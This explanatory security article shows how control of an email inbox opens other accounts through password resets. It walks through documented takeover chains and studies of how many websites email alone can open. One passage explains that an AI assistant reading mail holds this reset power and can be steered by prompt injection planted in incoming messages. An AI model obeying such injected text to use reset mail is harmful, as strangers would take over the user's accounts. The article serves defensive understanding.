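# How control of an email inbox opens other accounts, and what follows when an AI assistant can read and send mail

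## How a password reset by email works

A password reset lets someone who has forgotten the password to an online account set a new one. Most online services do this by sending a message to the email address they hold for the account, and whoever opens that message can choose the new password. The service cannot see who that person is, so it accepts current access to the inbox as proof of identity.

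This used to matter mainly to people whose mail a thief or a prying relative had got into, but it now matters to anyone thinking of connecting an assistant to a mailbox. An assistant here means an AI system that acts for a user through tools such as mail, a browser or files. It has to read the mail to summarise messages or draft a reply, and password reset messages arrive in the same inbox.

### One reset, step by step

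The procedure is broadly standard, though the details vary between websites. *Web password recovery* (Al Maqbali and Mitchell, 2018) divides it into making a request, checking that the request is valid, and setting up a working password. OWASP, a non-profit foundation that publishes web security guidance, provides instructions for developers in its *Forgot Password Cheat Sheet*.

To request a reset, the user clicks "forgot password" and enters a username or email address. Some sites add a puzzle to block automated requests, or a security question, but many don't check who is asking at this stage, so anyone who knows the address can start a reset. OWASP advises sites to give the same reply, after the same delay, whether or not an account exists, because otherwise strangers could use the form to find out who has an account. This precaution does not work against someone who can read the inbox,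 because they can enter the address and see whether a message arrives. The site should also leave the account unchanged until the user returns the token sent by email, or a stranger could lock people out by requesting resets.

The service generates a random string, called a token, links it to one user in its database and puts it into a web link. OWASP recommends that the token be long enough to resist guessing, work only once and expire. Some services use a short number instead. A six-digit number has only a million possible values, so the service protects it by limiting guesses. With ten tries, an attacker has a 1 in 100,000 chance of guessing correctly.

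Websites vary widely in how long a reset token stays valid. *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), from the US standards institute NIST, allows an emailed recovery code or link to stay valid for at most 24 hours, and one sent by text message for at most ten minutes. Al Maqbali and Mitchell found that one website's reset link still worked after at least five months.

The website sends the link or number to the user's address as ordinary email. The security of the reset depends on the assumption, stated by Al Maqbali and Mitchell, that only the user can read mail sent to that address.

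The link opens a page where the user types a new password twice. OWASP recommends that the site then have the user log in as usual, and that it end all other open sessions or offer to do so. Ending those sessions helps an owner remove an intruder, but an intruder who resets the password can log out the owner's devices in the same way.

Finally, the service tells the account holder that the password has changed. If the notice goes only to the inbox that received the reset email, an intruder who can delete mail may remove it before the owner sees it. *Account Recovery (v3)* (Saxe, 2021) therefore recommends sending such notices through every channel the user has agreed to. NIST requires a notice after every account recovery, and also requires a letter by post when the only other address on file is the one that received the code.

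### Sign-in links, codes and reminders

Several other kinds of message rely on the same proof. A sign-in link, also called a magic link, logs in whoever has it, without a password. Saxe classes sign-in links and emailed codes as bearer tokens and compares them to paper concert tickets, which admit whoever carries them. A reset is easier for the account's owner to notice than the use of a sign-in link, because the old password fails at the next login. A sign-in link leaves the password unchanged, so the only trace may be the message itself, or a login alert if the service sends one.

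A one-time code is a short-lived number, and what it proves depends on how the user gets it. A code sent by email proves access to the inbox, as a reset link does, while one sent by text message proves access to a phone number. An authenticator app shares a secret key with the service, and each computes the same code from that key and the current time. The code is never sent to the user, so someone reading the mailbox never sees it.

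Username reminders can help an intruder log in. Some services ask for a username that differs from the email address, and an intruder who has reset the password cannot log in without it. Li, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Account Recovery in the Wild and its Security Implications*, point out that many of these services will email a forgotten username on request or include it in the reset message.

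### Reading one message is enough

An intruder needs only the victim's address, a web browser and a look at the reset message before it expires. The intruder requests the reset on the service's own web page, so being able to send mail from the victim's account doesn't help with this attack. The intruder doesn't need the mailbox password either. *Reset power* is the ability to take over an account by receiving its recovery messages. Any person or program that can read the text of incoming mail in time has this power, even a program with "read-only" permission, provided the permission covers the contents of messages.

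Al Maqbali and Mitchell list several ways in which a third party comes to see reset mail, and most of them are mundane:

- A user forwards the message, by accident or on purpose.
- An employer redirects a sick employee's mail to a colleague, who may be a temporary worker.
- An address passes to a new owner after someone changes jobs or internet providers.
- A malicious phone app reads messages as they arrive.

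None of these readers has to know the mailbox password.

Reset links expire, so someone who obtains an archive of last year's mail should find only links that no longer work. Expiry gives less protection against someone with live access to the inbox, who can choose when to request a reset and wait for the email. Even if the link expires after ten minutes, a program that checks the inbox continuously has plenty of time to use it.

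A more promising defence is to tie the link to the browser that asked for it, so that a stolen link fails anywhere else. Van der Horst and Seamons (2008), in *Simple Authentication for the Web*, worked out a careful version. The website picks two random strings, *C* and *E*, and computes a third from them:

*U* = *E* ⊕ *C*

The symbol ⊕ stands for exclusive-or, which combines two values bit by bit. Applying it twice with the same value restores the original. The site keeps *C*, emails *E*, and stores *U* as a cookie in the browser that made the request. A login succeeds only if the site receives both *U* and *E*, because *U* ⊕ *E* gives *C*. An eavesdropper who intercepts only *E* learns nothing about *C*.

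Van der Horst and Seamons acknowledge a gap in the scheme. If the attacker submits the victim's address, the site puts *U* in the attacker's browser, and the attacker then needs only *E*. They considered an attacker who taps the connection between the website and the mail provider, or a dishonest provider, but anyone who can read the inbox is in the same position. Tying links to browsers therefore stops a person who comes across a link somebody else requested, but not a person who requests the link and can read the mailbox.

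An AI assistant with access to mail is one more reader of the inbox. Unlike a snooping colleague, it normally isn't trying to get into its user's accounts, but someone else may steer it. *Prompt injection* is text planted in an email or web page that an AI system treats as instructions. It can work because the underlying language model receives the user's request and the contents of the mail as the same kind of text, and does not always keep the two apart. Anyone can send mail to an email address, so a stranger who can request a password reset for that address can also send text to the assistant that will read the reset email.

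### Why services settled on email

*Email-based identification and authentication* (Garfinkel, 2003) is the early statement of the idea and gave the practice its name. The email address identifies the user, and the ability to receive mail there authenticates them. Garfinkel presented this as an alternative to public-key infrastructure, in which trusted bodies issue cryptographic certificates that vouch for people's identities, and claimed that it offered "functional security when used within a limited context". According to van der Horst and Seamons's summary of the case, the method's wide use was evidence that its risks were manageable, and the alternatives cost more than many websites could bear.

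The argument that email resets add little expense or effort has held up well. Nearly everyone who opens an online account already has an email address, and the service usually collects it anyway, as a username or for receipts. Li and colleagues add that having more accounts hardly increases the user's burden, since one inbox serves for all of them. Alternatives such as printed recovery codes require people to keep an extra secret safe for years, and Saxe notes that people lose the codes or fail to copy them down.

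The argument from wide use is weaker, because it shows only that websites can tolerate the risk. According to Li and colleagues, they can do so partly because resetting by email moves the responsibility for security from the website to the mail provider. A site can find its own losses tolerable while the risk from many sites accumulates in the inbox, and no single site has to account for the total. Garfinkel was aware of the problem. A catalogue entry on Garfinkel's 2005 doctoral thesis, *Email-Based Identification and Authentication* (2015), notes that the method lets people with access to email systems easily compromise further accounts. As a remedy, the entry offers challenge questions, such as asking for a mother's maiden name. Such questions are now discouraged. Saxe would keep them for the lowest-risk operations, as a last resort, and NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements*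 forbids services from prompting for them when a user chooses a password.

Since receiving an email is enough to get round a password, Van der Horst and Seamons asked why services keep passwords at all, and proposed logging in by email every time. They listed slow delivery, unencrypted mail, the habits of users and websites, and dependence on the mail provider as obstacles. Sites that reset passwords by email had already accepted the security risk. Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, reasoned the same way in a proposal for letting users prove to a website that they control an email address. It argued that because most logins come with an email reset, such a proof is in effect a universal login for most of the web.

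NIST currently bars sending login codes by email because a password alone may open the mailbox, others may intercept messages on the way, and attackers may reroute them. It exempts recovery codes from the ban, although all three weaknesses apply equally to them. The exemption looks like a concession to people who have lost their credentials and need some way back in, and NIST does restrict it for better-protected accounts.

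### The weakest method sets the level

Two stronger kinds of login have become common. *Two-factor authentication* requires two different proofs, usually a password plus a code or a device. A *passkey* replaces the typed password with a cryptographic key that stays on one device or syncs between devices through a provider such as Apple or Google. The device proves it has the key by signing a message from the website, so the user has no password to forget or type into a fake page.

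Whether a second factor or a passkey stops someone who can read the inbox depends on how the service handles recovery. If a site follows OWASP's advice and sends the user through the normal login after a reset, an intruder who has set a new password still can't log in without the code from the owner's phone. If that code arrives by email instead, the intruder can read it in the same inbox. A passkey gives no protection against such an intruder if the login page also offers to email a sign-in link.

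Li and colleagues provide the vocabulary for sorting such cases out. A *recovery method* is one complete way to regain an account. It may call for several proofs, and then the user must supply all of them. A service may offer several methods, and any one of them is enough. In set notation, a service might offer:

*m*₁ = {email}

*m*₂ = {text message, security question}

An attacker can recover an account by supplying every proof that any one of its recovery methods requires. Someone who can read the owner's inbox can therefore use a method that requires only access to email, even if the account has other recovery methods. Requiring a security question as well would make that method harder to use. Adding another recovery method cannot make the account safer and may make it less safe, although it does help owners who would otherwise lose access for good.

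Saxe's design rule is that account recovery must "meet or exceed" the security of the ordinary login. Saxe gives the example of family members who held shares through an online portal and could never remember the password. Each year the recovery page let them in after they entered a mother-in-law's maiden name and a wife's date of birth. It did not make them choose a new password or notify the account holder, so even a strong password did not protect the account from someone who knew those two facts.

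Under NIST's rules, a user recovering an account with two-factor login must provide two recovery codes obtained by different methods, provide one code and a login device or password that still works, or repeat the original identity check. An emailed code alone is not enough. The rules are written for US government services, and private companies don't have to follow them. Most of the large websites that Li and colleagues examined accepted email alone.

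The weakest recovery method can be hard to find because the settings page may not list them all. OWASP tells services to make sure that users can always regain access, even if they have to contact support staff, so a support agent who can restore access is also a recovery method. The mailbox has recovery methods too. A reset message doesn't help a user who can't open the inbox it is sent to, so email providers commonly ask for a second email address or a phone number. Anyone who can read that second inbox may be able to reset the password for the first, and then the passwords for accounts that send their reset messages there.

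## Documented takeovers that ran through an inbox

In August 2012, attackers who wanted the Twitter username of Mat Honan, a technology journalist at *Wired*, took over his Apple account. They used its mailbox to reset his Gmail password, and then used Gmail to reset his Twitter password. A *takeover chain* is a sequence like this, in which control of one account gives an attacker what they need to take over the next.

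Honan's chain is unusually well documented, but there are also good records of four others that began differently: a breach at Twitter in 2009, an attack through the internet company Cloudflare in 2012, the loss of the Twitter username @N in 2014, and the hijacking of a software package called ctx in 2022. The public knows about them because the targets were prominent or chose to publish what went wrong, so they show how chains work but can't be used to estimate how common they are. No AI assistant was involved in any of them, but in most the attacker relied on the ability to reset passwords through email, which an assistant that can read mail also has.

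### The attack on Mat Honan

Honan (2012), in *How Apple and Amazon Security Flaws Led to My Epic Hacking*, reconstructed the attack from Apple's support records, message timestamps in his mailbox, and conversations with one of the attackers, who called himself Phobia. Phobia explained the method after Honan agreed not to press charges. Phobia said the attackers had nothing against Honan and simply liked his three-character username, @mat.

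Honan's Twitter profile linked to his personal website, which gave his Gmail address. Phobia guessed that Twitter had the same address on file and entered it on Google's account recovery page. He didn't go through with the recovery, because the page had already shown him the backup address to which Google would send a reset message, partly masked as m••••n@me.com.

Masking an address like this is meant to remind the owner where to look while hiding the address from strangers. But Honan used the same prefix, mhonan, at Gmail, me.com and *Wired*, so anyone who had his Gmail address could fill in the missing letters. Google also left the domain visible. Because Apple ran me.com, the attackers could tell that Honan had an Apple account, and they already knew a way to get into those.

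At the time, according to Honan, Apple's telephone support would issue a temporary password to a caller who gave a billing address and the last four digits of a payment card, even if the caller couldn't answer the account's security questions. Honan's billing address was in the public registration record for his web domain. To get the card digits, Phobia's partner persuaded Amazon's telephone staff that he was Honan, partly by quoting details he had added to the account himself, and had them register a new email address for it. He then used a password reset sent to that address to get into the account, which showed the last four digits of each stored card.

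Honan's main complaint was that Amazon treated the four digits as harmless enough to display, while Apple treated them as proof of identity. Each company's rule looked tolerable by itself, and neither company had any reason to study the other's.

The rest took less than an hour on the afternoon of Friday 3 August:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 4:33 | A caller claiming to be Honan tells Apple support that he can't get into his me.com mail. Apple issues a temporary password. |
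| 4:50 | Apple's password reset message reaches the me.com inbox. The attackers move it to the trash and use its link to set a permanent password. |
| 4:52 | Google's recovery message for the Gmail account reaches the same inbox. |
| 4:54 | A notice arrives that the Google password has changed. |
| 5:00 | The attackers erase Honan's iPhone remotely. |
| 5:01 | They erase his iPad. |
| 5:02 | They reset his Twitter password. |
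| 5:05 | They erase his MacBook. At about the same time they delete his Google account. |
| 5:10 | Honan calls Apple. |
| 5:12 | The attackers post a message on his Twitter account taking credit. |

The attackers reset Honan's Twitter password twelve minutes after Apple's reset message arrived. Honan had little chance to intervene. He rarely checked the me.com mailbox, and the attackers moved to the trash the one message there that might have alerted him to the loss of his Apple account. He first noticed a problem when his phone switched itself off at about five o'clock, and he took it for a software fault. By then the attackers already had his Gmail account.

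### What each account supplied to the next

The attackers deceived a person at only two points. Amazon's support desk gave them the card digits, and Apple's gave them a password in return for those digits. They then used the ordinary reset procedure, which did not require a mistake by staff at Google or Twitter. Google sent a recovery message to the backup address Honan had registered, and the attackers then used the Gmail account to reset the Twitter password.

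The Apple password also controlled Apple's "Find My" service, which lets the owner of a lost device erase it remotely. The attackers used it to erase Honan's devices and keep him from getting back into his accounts while they held the Twitter name. The MacBook held more than a year of photographs, covering his daughter's whole life, and he had no backup. Whoever orders the erasure chooses a four-digit code that can reverse it, so only the attackers had the code. In an account access graph, a diagram with arrows from each account to whatever it opens, the Apple account would have one arrow to Gmail and three to his devices.

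Honan then had more trouble proving his identity to Apple than the impostor had. His call lasted an hour and a half. The agent had misheard his surname and opened the account of a Mr Herman, so Honan couldn't answer the security questions. The agent didn't mention until Honan asked that someone had called about his account half an hour earlier.

Honan wrote that the attack would have stopped at Google's recovery page if his backup address had been with a company other than Apple, or if he had turned on two-factor authentication for Gmail. Google showed the masked backup address only because two-factor authentication was off. Elsewhere in the article he says only that two-factor authentication might have prevented the attack, and this weaker claim is easier to defend. It would have protected his Gmail account and, through it, his Twitter account, but his Apple account and devices would still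 have been open to anyone who guessed that mhonan@me.com existed.

Both companies changed their procedures within days. Amazon said it had closed the weakness on the Monday afternoon after the attack, SecurityWeek reported. According to Silicon Republic's *Amazon and Apple make security changes following hack attack on Wired reporter* (2012), Amazon stopped letting customers change account settings by telephone, and Apple then suspended password resets by telephone. An Apple representative quoted by the privacy professionals' association IAPP (2012) said telephone resets would return with stronger identity checks. Honan said in an interview carried in Alabama Public Radio's *Hackers Wreak Havoc On 'Wired' Writer's Digital Life* that, in the meantime, customers had to go online and take steps such as answering security questions.

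Apple at first blamed the incident on staff not completely following its internal policies. Honan disputed this. Apple's support staff had told him twice that the billing address and card digits were all they needed, and the following Monday *Wired* got into a different account with the same two kinds of information. Apple's decision to suspend all telephone resets also suggests that the procedure was at fault, not just one careless agent.

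These changes closed the way into the me.com mailbox but did not alter the two resets that followed, at Google and Twitter. Those resets would still work today against any account that allows recovery by email alone.

### A recovery mailbox that someone else could register

Unlike Honan, who still owned his backup address but seldom checked it, a Twitter employee had lost hers without noticing. In 2009 an intruder calling himself Hacker Croll used it to get into her personal Gmail account and from there into the company's documents. Computerworld's *Hacker broke into Twitter email with help from Hotmail* retells the method he described to the news site TechCrunch.

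Croll asked Gmail to reset the employee's password. Gmail sent a message to her secondary address and showed him a hint, which revealed only that the domain began with *h*. Croll guessed Hotmail, Microsoft's free mail service. He tried to recover the Hotmail account too and found that it was dormant. Microsoft let new users register dormant addresses, so he registered it, asked Gmail for another reset, and received the message there. Computerworld also mentions personal questions, whose likely answers Croll had researched online, but doesn't make clear when in the sequence they came up.

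The weak point was an address the employee had presumably entered in her Gmail settings years before. Gmail could not detect that the address now had a different owner. The attacker did not have to deceive a mailbox provider over the phone, and a stronger Gmail password would not have prevented the takeover.

To keep the employee from noticing the reset at her next login, Croll restored her original Gmail password. He worked it out from her old mail, where the same password kept appearing in confirmation messages from several websites. She could then log in as usual while he read her messages and downloaded the attachments.

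She used that password for her work account too. Twitter kept its mail and internal documents on Google Apps, Google's service for companies, and the repeated password let Croll in. Attachments there contained other employees' usernames and passwords. According to Softpedia's *Hacker has leveraged on security weaknesses that most Internet users often overlook*, he could eventually open several employees' accounts at Amazon, PayPal, AT&T, iTunes and other services, as well as the GoDaddy account through which Twitter managed its domain names.

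Twitter confirmed the outline of the attack in a blog post on 15 July 2009. It said that an intruder had got into an administrative employee's personal mailbox and, it believed, found information there that gave access to her Google Apps account. It also said that, at about the same time, someone got into the personal mailbox of chief executive Evan Williams's wife and from there into his Amazon and PayPal accounts, but not his email. Computerworld, following TechCrunch, reported that Croll did break into Williams's work email. Twitter's post supports the path from personal mailbox to company documents, but the evidence for the Hotmail step and the full extent of the damage comes mainly from Croll himself.

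*In the Matter of Twitter, Inc* (2010), a complaint by the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, describes another incident at Twitter that spring. In late April 2009 an intruder got into an employee's personal email account and found two passwords that had been stored there in plain text for at least six months. They were similar enough to the employee's administrative password that the intruder could work it out. With that password the intruder could read any Twitter user's private messages, and reset at least one user's password. The complaint describes this separately from the theft of documents and doesn't name the intruder. It also says that until July 2008 Twitter had no company email and told its employees to use personal accounts for work.

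Neither intruder needed a new reset link to get from the personal mailbox into Twitter's systems. An archive of old mail is therefore dangerous even after the reset links in it have expired, because someone who can search years of messages can find passwords and learn where the owner has accounts.

### An administrator who received copies of customers' reset messages

Cloudflare protects and speeds up other companies' websites. To do so, it manages their DNS records, the public entries that direct browsers and mail to the right servers. On 1 June 2012 an attacker got into one customer's Cloudflare account and changed those records. The attacker did this by reading the customer's password reset email in a mailbox at Cloudflare, without using the customer's own mailbox.

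An attacker took over the personal Gmail account of Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, through his voicemail, although the account had a random password of more than twenty characters that he used nowhere else. According to Cloudflare's *Post Mortem* (2012), the attacker called AT&T, Prince's phone company, pretending to be him. The caller couldn't answer the security question, but the agent accepted the last four digits of a social security number instead and redirected Prince's voicemail to another number. Google's recovery process then telephoned Prince and, when he didn't pick up, left the recovery code on the voicemail. SecurityWeek reports that Prince ignored a call from an unfamiliar number at 11:39 and received an email from Google at 11:40 saying that his password had changed. *Post Mortem* first suggested that the attacker had got Google's recovery system to add a false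 backup address, but updates over the following week replaced that explanation with the voicemail one.

When Cloudflare first set up its company mail, also on Google Apps, Prince listed his personal Gmail address as the recovery address for his work account. The attacker asked Google to reset the work password and collected the reset message from the personal Gmail account. Two-factor authentication, which every Cloudflare mail account required, should have stopped this. Google found that a flaw in "the account recovery flow for some accounts" had let the attacker bypass the second factor, and fixed it within a day.

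As an administrator, Prince could reach other mailboxes at Cloudflare. One of them received a copy of every password reset message the company sent to its customers. Staff had set up the copies to find faults and, according to the company, to watch for improper reset requests. The attacker requested a reset for the targeted customer, read the copy and logged in. Claburn (2012), in *Google Apps Security Beat By CloudFlare Hackers*, identifies the customer as the message board 4chan, whose visitors were redirected to the Twitter page of a group called UGNazi.

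Prince's *The Four Critical Security Flaws that Resulted in Last Friday's Hack* lists four failures: AT&T's redirection of the voicemail, Google's use of voicemail for a recovery code, a flaw that let the attacker bypass two-factor authentication, and Cloudflare's copying of reset messages. The copying turned the compromise of an executive's mailbox into a risk for every customer. Prince noted that many companies use email as a cheap way to keep logs, and told them to stop. A work mailbox can therefore open accounts through the copies and forwarded messages it receives, as well as the accounts registered to its address.

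Prince saw Google's notice within minutes, Cloudflare knew senior people at Google, and its staff reset passwords and ended sessions during the attack. The attackers still had about an hour and 35 minutes in the Gmail account and 28 minutes, probably with interruptions, in the company's mail. Few people could respond as quickly on their own. Honan had no security team, and his attackers finished in a third of the time.

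Afterwards Cloudflare stopped sending the copies, cancelled the reset links in its logs and removed Prince's personal address from anything connected to the company. It searched the mailboxes and found some customers' API keys, which let outside programs act on a Cloudflare account, so it replaced every customer's keys. It also switched from verification over phone networks to codes from an authenticator app. Google appeared to have dropped voice calls from Gmail's recovery process within a week. By the end of June, according to Cloudflare, the FBI had arrested most if not all of the people involved.

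### Taking the domain behind the mailbox

Many people and nearly all companies use email addresses on their own domain, such as name@example.com. The domain's DNS records determine where mail to those addresses is delivered. Someone who can edit the records can redirect new messages to their own server without the mailbox password or help from the mail provider. The account that controls the records is usually held with a *registrar*, a company that sells and manages domain names.

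Naoki Hiroshima, a software engineer, lost his domains this way in January 2014. He had the Twitter username @N and said someone had once offered him $50,000 for it. He was used to getting Twitter password reset messages he hadn't requested, but this time the attacker went to GoDaddy, the registrar that managed his domains. Computerworld's *GoDaddy owns up to role in Twitter account hijacking incident* reports that GoDaddy admitted an employee had been tricked into helping.

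The companies and the attacker disagreed about the details. The attacker told Hiroshima that a PayPal agent had given him the last four digits of a payment card, and that GoDaddy's agent had asked for six digits and let him guess the other two. PayPal said that someone had tried to get the information and failed. GoDaddy said that the caller already had much of the information he needed and that its employee had supplied the rest. The source of the card digits is unclear, but nobody disputes that GoDaddy's support staff let the attacker in.

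Once inside, the attacker changed all the details on record. To get the account back, Hiroshima filed a report and sent GoDaddy a copy of his government ID. This didn't help, because a support desk checks callers against its records, which now held the attacker's details.

Control of the domain gave the attacker Hiroshima's main email address, which he used to reset the password of Hiroshima's Facebook account. He could not take the Twitter account the same way. Hiroshima had suspected that @N was the real target and had moved his Twitter account to a Gmail address, so a reset message would no longer go to the stolen domain. This put @N outside the attacker's *reach*, the set of accounts that someone can take, directly or through a chain of takeovers, from a given starting point.

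The attacker still got the username through extortion, offering to return the domains, email and Facebook account in exchange for it. He suggested that he would otherwise transfer the domains away, which would have hurt Hiroshima's websites immediately and been hard to undo. Hiroshima gave in and renamed his account @N_is_stolen. Twitter returned the username to him some weeks later, according to SC Media's *Twitter contacts extorted user, restores coveted ‘@N’ handle*.

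eWeek's *Twitter User Account Stolen Through Social Engineering* (2014) argued that two-factor authentication would not have saved the username, because the attack went through the registrar's staff. But Hiroshima recommended it and thought it had probably kept the attacker out of his PayPal account. Both views can be right. A second factor on Twitter would have blocked a reset, but the attacker never managed one. A second factor on the GoDaddy account could have protected it only if support staff could not waive the requirement for a convincing caller.

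Hiroshima also concluded that a Gmail address is safer for logins than one on a personal domain, and eWeek agreed, as long as the owner turns on two-factor authentication. A Gmail address doesn't depend on a domain registrar, but it still depends on Google's account recovery process. Attackers had used that process to get into the personal accounts of both Honan and Prince less than two years earlier, and neither account had two-factor authentication.

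### When the domain expires

If a domain's owner stops paying the yearly registration fee, anyone can eventually buy the domain. The buyer can then set up a mail server and receive whatever people send to the old addresses, including password reset emails. This resembles the 2009 case of the dormant Hotmail account, except that one purchase gives the buyer control of every address on the domain.

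Someone did this in May 2022 to the owner of ctx, a small package on the Python Package Index (PyPI), where programmers download shared Python code. The owner had uploaded it in 2014 and had not released a version since. By 2022 the domain of the account's email address had expired. Python Security's *Account Takeover and Malicious Replacement of ctx Project* lists the steps of the takeover, with times to the second.

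On 10 May someone tried to reset the account's password. Python Security doesn't explain the attempt. On 14 May at 18:40 (UTC) a new owner registered the domain. Twelve minutes later they had reset the PyPI password, and 26 minutes after that they uploaded the first malicious version of the package. The account had no second factor. The new versions collected the *environment variables* of any computer that ran them and sent these to a server on the internet. Environment variables are settings in which programmers often keep passwords and access keys.

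The package had been drawing about 1,600 downloads a day. PyPI's administrators learned of the takeover only on 24 May, from outside reports, and removed the package that morning. They estimated that malicious copies had been downloaded 27,000 times. Most of the increase over normal traffic came from mirrors, servers that copy everything on PyPI automatically, which means that far fewer than 27,000 people would have run the code.

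To PyPI, the takeover looked like any other password reset. The attacker never dealt with a support desk or entered the owner's old mailbox. The new mailbox would have held none of the owner's past correspondence, so the attacker could not search it for old passwords as Croll had.

The incident report raised the idea of checking for expired domains continually and freezing the accounts concerned, and warned that this would create more work for PyPI's moderators and administrators. PyPI's *Preventing Domain Resurrection Attacks* (2025) describes the gentler version that it eventually adopted. PyPI now checks every day whether the domains of its users' email addresses have changed status. It relies on the stages that an expired domain commonly goes through:

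- a renewal grace period of up to 45 days, during which the owner can renew at the regular price;
- a redemption period of 30 days, during which the owner can still recover the domain for a higher fee;
- five days in which the domain awaits deletion, after which anyone can register it.

When an expired domain enters the redemption period, PyPI marks the addresses on it as unverified and stops sending them password resets. On the usual timetable, this happens about 35 days before a stranger could buy the domain. Between early June and mid-August 2025, PyPI unverified more than 1,800 addresses. The count includes every address on a lapsing domain, whether or not anyone tried to exploit it. PyPI mentions one known attack of this kind on its own projects, in 2022, and others at similar package services. Out-of-date recovery addresses are therefore common enough for an attacker to look for them.

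PyPI calls the measure imperfect. It doesn't detect a domain that changes hands without expiring, because PyPI assumes both parties agreed to the transfer. A thief who seized an active domain through its registrar, as in the @N case, would get past the check. So would someone who re-registered a dormant address at a large mail provider, whose domain never lapses. A second factor partly protects accounts with any activity since the start of 2024, because the attacker would also need that factor or have to go through a full account recovery.

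PyPI staff may ask a user who needs full account recovery for other proof of identity, often through accounts on other services. PyPI notes that if those accounts use the same expired address, an attacker can take them over first and use them to make the recovery request look genuine. It therefore tells users to protect those accounts with two-factor authentication too. It also advises anyone whose only verified address is on a custom domain to add a second one from a well-known provider. The second address lets the owner regain access after PyPI stops trusting the first, but it is also another inbox to protect.

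### The five chains compared

The last column lists changes that, in hindsight, would have stopped each attack as it was carried out. A persistent attacker might have found another route. The person who got into Prince's Gmail account in June 2012, for instance, had apparently been trying since May.

| Case | Way in | Mailbox used | Final target | What would have stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
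| Mat Honan, 2012 | Apple's telephone support gave an impostor a temporary password | me.com, then Gmail | Twitter username @mat | Two-factor authentication on Gmail, or a backup address outside Apple |
| Twitter, 2009 | The intruder registered an employee's dormant Hotmail address | Hotmail, then personal Gmail, then work mail | Company documents | An up-to-date recovery address, or a separate password for work |
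| Cloudflare, 2012 | AT&T's support desk redirected the chief executive's voicemail | Personal Gmail, then company mail | A customer's website | No personal recovery address on the work account, or no copies of customers' reset messages |
| @N, 2014 | GoDaddy's support desk gave an impostor control of the domain | An address on the victim's own domain | Twitter username @N, by extortion | Stricter identity checks at GoDaddy; changing the address on Twitter stopped the reset but not the extortion |
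| ctx, 2022 | The attacker bought the expired email domain | A new mailbox at the owner's old address | A software package on PyPI | Renewing the domain, or two-factor authentication on PyPI |

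## How many accounts a typical inbox can open

At most large websites, someone who can read the owner's inbox can get into an account protected only by a password. Wang, Arora and Reiter (2025), in *The 2FA Illusion*, found this was true at 44 of the 49 websites they tested in 2024. Of the 33 sites that offered two-factor authentication, 18 still let a user reset the password by email when it was turned on, but only 6 allowed access to the account through email alone.

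Researchers get such numbers by opening their own accounts and acting as if they had lost a password or a phone, so the results are counts of websites. The number of accounts one person's inbox can open depends on which sites they have accounts on and how they have set them up.

### Fifty large websites in 2024

Wang and colleagues chose ten sites each from shopping, social media, entertainment and travel, plus five email providers and five financial companies. The sites included Amazon, Facebook, Netflix, Delta, Gmail and PayPal. Between August and October 2024, a researcher tested every site by hand, logging in with the default settings and then clicking "forgot password" in a private browser window. If the site offered two-factor authentication, the researcher turned it on and repeated both procedures. A second researcher repeated all the tests, and they redid any step where their notes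 disagreed.

One site required two proofs of identity from the start, and the other 49 let users log in with one. At eight of these, the login page accepted an emailed code or link, so someone who could read the inbox could log in without resetting the password. At another 36, they could get in by resetting the password through email.

| What the intruder can use | One-proof login, directly (of 49) | One-proof login, with resets (of 49) | Two-factor login, directly (of 33) | Two-factor login, with resets (of 33) |
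|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email | 8 | 44 | 0 | 6 |
| Text messages | 8 | 31 | 0 | 9 |
| Authenticator app | 0 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Passkey | 15 | 15 | 10 | 10 |
| Phone, without its email | 20 | 34 | 14 | 23 |
| Phone, with its email | 22 | 48 | 14 | 33 |

"Phone" here combines text messages, the authenticator app and passkeys. The passkey row is the same with or without resets because no site let users reset a password with a passkey.

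Some of the five sites that email alone did not open were no better protected. Three let in anyone who could receive the owner's text messages, and a fourth accepted either a text code or an authenticator code. Only the fifth required two things, an emailed code and the answer to a security question.

### Combining the login and reset rules

Wang and colleagues wrote each site's rules as logical formulas. *X* stands for getting into the account, *P* for the password, *S* for a code sent by text message and *E* for an emailed code or link. The arrow ⇐ means "follows from", ∧ means "and", and ∨ means "or". Suppose a site asks for a password and a text code at login, and lets a user who has forgotten the password reset it with a text code:

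*X* ⇐ *P* ∧ *S*

*P* ⇐ *S*

Anyone who receives the text codes can create a new password, so *S* can replace *P* in the first line. That gives *X* ⇐ *S* ∧ *S*, and since asking for the same proof twice adds nothing, it shortens to:

*X* ⇐ *S*

If a site sends both login codes and password resets by text message, the owner goes through two steps at every login, but an intruder needs only access to the text messages. The same is true of email. If a site asks for a password and an emailed code, and also resets the password by email, then control of the inbox is enough to open the account (*X* ⇐ *E*).

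The outcome is different when login and reset use separate channels. Suppose the site asks for a password and a text code at login but resets the password by email:

*X* ⇐ *P* ∧ *S*

*P* ⇐ *E*

Replacing *P* with *E* gives *X* ⇐ *E* ∧ *S*. The old password no longer protects the account, since an intruder who can read only the inbox can set a new one, but they still need a text code to get in.

With two-factor authentication on, 18 of the 33 sites reset the password by email alone, and 12 accepted an emailed code as the second factor at login. Only six did both. At the other 12 of those 18 sites, the second factor stopped an intruder who had already changed the password.

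Real sites usually offer a choice of second factor, which makes the formulas longer. Four of the 33 accepted a password together with any one of an authenticator code (*A*), an emailed code or a text code:

*X* ⇐ (*P* ∧ *A*) ∨ (*P* ∧ *E*) ∨ (*P* ∧ *S*)

If such a site also resets passwords by email, the formula becomes (*E* ∧ *A*) ∨ *E* ∨ (*E* ∧ *S*). An intruder with the inbox can use the middle option, so the expression reduces to *E*. Wang and colleagues did these reductions with Karnaugh maps, a grid method engineers use to simplify circuits. The result means an authenticator app adds no protection against someone reading the mail if the site accepts an emailed code instead. Because the researchers recorded every second factor a site supported, an owner who can register only an app may be safer than the count suggests.

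A tally of the patterns that Wang and colleagues list shows how much an intruder gains from a second channel. Email alone opens six of the 33 sites and text messages alone open nine, but the two together open 25. Anyone who lets the same program read both their mail and their text messages therefore loses most of the second factor's protection.

Judging roughly from the published totals, turning on two-factor authentication wherever it is offered would protect about half of the accounts that email could otherwise open, but more than a third of all 50 would stay open. Seventeen of the 50 sites offered no second factor, and email failed to open at most five of those, so it opened at least 12. Adding the six sites where a second factor did not help leaves between 18 and 23 accounts open to someone who can read the inbox.

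### What happens after the new password

Some sites log the user in automatically after a password reset. Krause, Suray and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of the Security, Usability, and Automation Capabilities of Password Update*, opened accounts on 111 popular sites between September 2024 and February 2025, leaving optional two-factor authentication off. Of the 109 sites where they could examine a reset, 51 did this, which OWASP advises against.

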